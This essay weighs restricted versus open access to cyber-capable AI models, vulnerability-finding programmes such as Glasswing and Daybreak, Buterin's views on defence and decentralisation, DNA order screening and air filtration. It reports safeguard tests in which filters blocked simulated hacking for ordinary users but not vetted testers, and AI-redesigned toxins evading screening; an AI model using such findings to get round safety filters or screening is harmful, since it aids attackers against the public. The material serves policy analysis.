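Restricting access can keep a model's strongest abilities from most people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated hacking operations five times each. Under the safeguards for ordinary users, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the safeguards for approved testing teams, the filters blocked none, and the model completed 34 attempts. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a persistent attacker might still find a way past the filters.

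But filters block defenders too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for members of Daybreak Blue, the basic tier for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the more selective Red tier, completed 95%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports researchers' complaints that the limits on Blue put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

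Restricting access also gives more power to whoever grants it. Anthropic works with the US government to vet applicants for its least restricted tier, so a European power company needs approval from both an American company and American officials to use that tier. Foreign users suddenly lost access in June 2026, so the power company has good reason to worry about relying on them.

Researchers anywhere can study an open-weight model, adapt it and keep using it during a political dispute. But attackers can do the same, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. The case for restricting a model is therefore strongest when attackers have nothing comparable. Once they can download a model nearly as good, withholding a slightly better one from independent researchers protects few people.

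One compromise is to give defenders early access and release the model more widely later. Suppose attackers will get an equally good tool in six months, and defenders know of 1,000 flaws. If they fix 100 a month, 400 remain when the attackers catch up. If they fix ten a month, 940 remain and the head start has achieved little. In June, Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, so defenders would need to fix flaws quickly for early access to help much.

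### Does easy defence keep power dispersed?

Buterin claims that defence and decentralisation support each other. Small self-governing communities can survive where defence is easy, as Switzerland has with help from its mountains. He expects war, followed by rule by the strongest, where defence is hard. Strong encryption is a good example because it lets one person protect private messages from a powerful government at almost no cost.

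The claim is weaker when protection is expensive. A medieval castle helped a lord resist the king, which dispersed power, but it also helped him control the peasants outside. Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". So he accepts that defence needs to be affordable for ordinary people as well as easy.

Defence and decentralisation also conflict when safety depends on the least careful participant. If every laboratory chooses its own precautions for containing a dangerous virus, one careless laboratory can put the public at risk, so an enforced common rule would probably work better. Buterin replies that a central authority can itself be the source of danger, and points to the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. This is a good reason to limit and inspect central authorities,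 but it doesn't show how to make the most careless laboratory cooperate without one.

Defences tend to support decentralisation when small groups can afford them and they work without everyone's cooperation. Home air filters and encryption meet both conditions, but missile defence is too expensive for small groups, and pathogen containment needs everyone to cooperate.

### A head start for chosen defenders

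Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

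The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released about 9,300 patches so far. That is roughly one patch for every 14 flaws, although a patch can fix several. The results look better for Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

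Mozilla has staff to repair its own code, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) tracks what happened to the flaws its models found in open-source software, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

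The reports include 3,225 that no outside firm had checked. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of everything reported to them. That share should rise, because many reports were recent and maintainers usually have 90 days before the details become public. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in May that some overloaded maintainers had already asked the company to send reports more slowly.

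VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and judged another six minor. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the danger was exaggerated, or that developers fixed the flaws in time.

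The ledger also lists about 1,670 findings as duplicates. Some may repeat Anthropic's own reports, but others suggest that somebody else would have found the same flaws anyway. This reduces the credit Anthropic deserves for finding these flaws, but it makes fixing them more urgent, since an attacker with a similar tool might find them too.

Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic would not release enough detail to explain why so few flaws had patches. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets people check later that it has not altered the record, but the fingerprint does not show whether the flaw was serious.

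OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, had approved about 2,000 organisations by September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company aims to deliver within six months. Most of this is probably the price of OpenAI's own services, so the company may spend much less. This help goes first to American water companies, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff. Murphy and Stone worried about these same organisations, but the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, and foreign organisations have to wait longer.

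The best evidence that such access can protect people comes from Poland. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the national cyber agency used the company's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the agency confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. In a separate review of 27 software projects by European Union agencies, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Curl's experience was much worse, so having people check reports carefully before sending them may matter as much as the model.

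An organisation that never installs updates gains little from any of this. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers legally liable if an AI system hijacks their machines and uses them in a catastrophic attack. This would give neglectful firms a reason to improve, but it would also punish a small hospital that was itself a victim and could not afford better security.

### A shield for a whole country

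Britain's NCSC announced Cyber Shield in July 2026 to protect government networks and essential services with AI agents. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend against attacks as they happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each organisation would control its own agents, which would share warnings with the others. The plan also includes automatic nationwide blocking of malicious websites and networks.

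Most of Britain's planned "Cyber Shield" does not yet exist. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and that the NCSC has set no timetable. It is too early to judge the plan's cost or effect. Small firms would have to wait for a later, commercial stage.

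Cyber Shield is also a test of Buterin's claim. Local control of the agents would disperse power, while nationwide blocking would concentrate it. A central blocklist can protect a firm with no security staff, but a government could also use it to block a lawful website. An independent appeals process would reduce this risk if it worked quickly enough to help a business blocked by mistake.

### Paying for repairs

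Spending even a small amount on shared software can benefit many people, but the money often comes late. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web, received only about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. Technology companies then pledged nearly $4 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. The money paid for developers and a security audit.

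Germany has since tried to act earlier through its Sovereign Tech Agency, which had invested more than €20 million in about 60 open-source projects by the end of 2024. It is hard to say how many attacks this prevented, and thousands of other projects got nothing. A funder also has to find the neglected projects, which may be as obscure as XZ Utils was.

Buterin has worked on *quadratic funding*, which lets the public choose. Each project receives:

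total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are individual donations, and a sponsor pays the difference between the donations and the total. A project gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The method rewards broad support, but Buterin acknowledges that it can become a popularity contest in which software that works in the background gets nothing. He now favours asking jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, then using AI models to extend their answers to thousands of projects.

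Money may not help if it pays only for more bug reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme is meant to reduce maintainers' work. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT 5.5 Cyber* reports that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits remove duplicates, check how serious each flaw is and write patches before maintainers see the results. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part. But this kind of help is much harder to copy than a scanning program because it needs skilled people.

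### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check requested sequences against lists of dangerous ones and ask customers what they want them for. The computer check is cheap, and most of the cost is expert time spent on false alarms. Members of the main industry group, which has claimed to represent about 80% of the world market, have promised to screen orders. Little public evidence exists on how many attacks screening has prevented, partly because deterred attackers leave no record.

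Screening is close to a weakest-link problem, since a customer whom one company refuses may try another that doesn't screen. A national law could cover every supplier in a country, but not suppliers abroad. Strict rules could also burden small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

AI can help both attackers and defenders. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could alter known toxins so that some screening programs failed to recognise them. The team warned suppliers before publishing, and updated software then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team also gave the most sensitive details only to vetted researchers. Publishing everything at once might have helped attackers before it helped defenders.

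In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally. A model that helps scientists design medicines may also help someone design a harmful substance, and a request to test a computer for weaknesses can look identical whether it comes from the owner or an intruder. Limiting what a tool can do may therefore also slow protective work. In one survey they cite, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

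The cost of finding software flaws with AI does not favour defenders over attackers either. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on using GPT-6 Cyber to examine Linux. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. That is about $2,000 for each new flaw. A charitable foundation could afford this, and so could a rich criminal gang with access to a similar model. Outsiders have done little to verify the results.

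### Protection that is hard to misuse

Some biological defences are of very little use to an attacker. An air filter removes particles whatever disease they carry, so it can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. A portable unit costs a few hundred dollars, plus electricity and replacement filters, and protects everyone in the room.

Some old evidence suggests that cleaning the air can work very well. When measles spread through schools near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught it in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials in other schools had weaker results, probably because children also caught diseases on buses and at home. Air cleaning therefore needs to cover many places where people meet, but crowded homes and poor schools are likely to get it last.

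Partial defences can be enough when people combine them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves transmission and masks cut the remainder by 40%, each infected person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades like this, with people using pocket air testers to know when to put on a mask.

Vaccines cost more but can protect people almost anywhere. The United States committed about $18 billion to speeding up COVID-19 vaccines. One estimate is that vaccination prevented about 14 million deaths worldwide in its first year, while a later study estimated about 2.5 million by 2024. But poor countries got their doses late. The first estimate implies that vaccinating 40% of people in every low-income country by the end of 2021 would have more than doubled the deaths prevented there.

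Disease surveillance makes the other defences faster. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone in the city had become paralysed, and health officials offered booster vaccines to nearly a million children. Testing sewage is cheap because one sample can cover a whole neighbourhood, but it misses people whose homes aren't connected to a sewer. Officials must also be ready to act on an early warning for it to protect anyone.

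### Four questions for a small budget

A small funder or team cannot pay for a national shield or a vaccine programme. It can compare smaller projects by asking four questions.

*Does the work spread by copying?* A repair to a shared program can reach every user at almost no extra cost. An air filter protects only one room, but a good trial of filters could persuade thousands of schools to buy them. The funder should also ask who else would copy the work, since attackers copied ARTEX.

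To benefit the public, a defensive tool should also protect people who adopt late, because most people will not read a security report or change their habits. A router that installs its own updates protects owners who never think about it, and a school's air filter protects children whose parents have never heard of it. A tool that only expert security teams can use mainly helps organisations that were already fairly safe.

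A school can switch off a noisy filter, and a project can withdraw a faulty patch, but publishing a dangerous biological method or a set of model weights cannot be undone. Before an irreversible release, a team should consult people who disagree with it, to guard against the unilateralist's curse.

A grant makes more difference if no one else would have funded the same work. Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, so another $100,000 for AI scanning would add about 0.1%. The same sum would add 2.5% to the $4 million Anthropic gave to help open-source maintainers. Since repairs are the bottleneck, a small grant will probably change more if it pays someone to check reports and write patches than if it pays for more scanning.

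A rough calculation can combine the answers. Suppose $150,000 would pay for a second maintainer on a neglected project for a year, with a 2% chance of preventing an attack that would do $100 million of damage. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would have paid, the expected benefit is $1 million, almost seven times the cost. If the chance of preventing an attack is only 0.2%, the expected benefit falls to $100,000 and the grant is not worth making on these grounds. A funder planning several such grants should therefore spend some of the money finding out how often attackers target projects like these.
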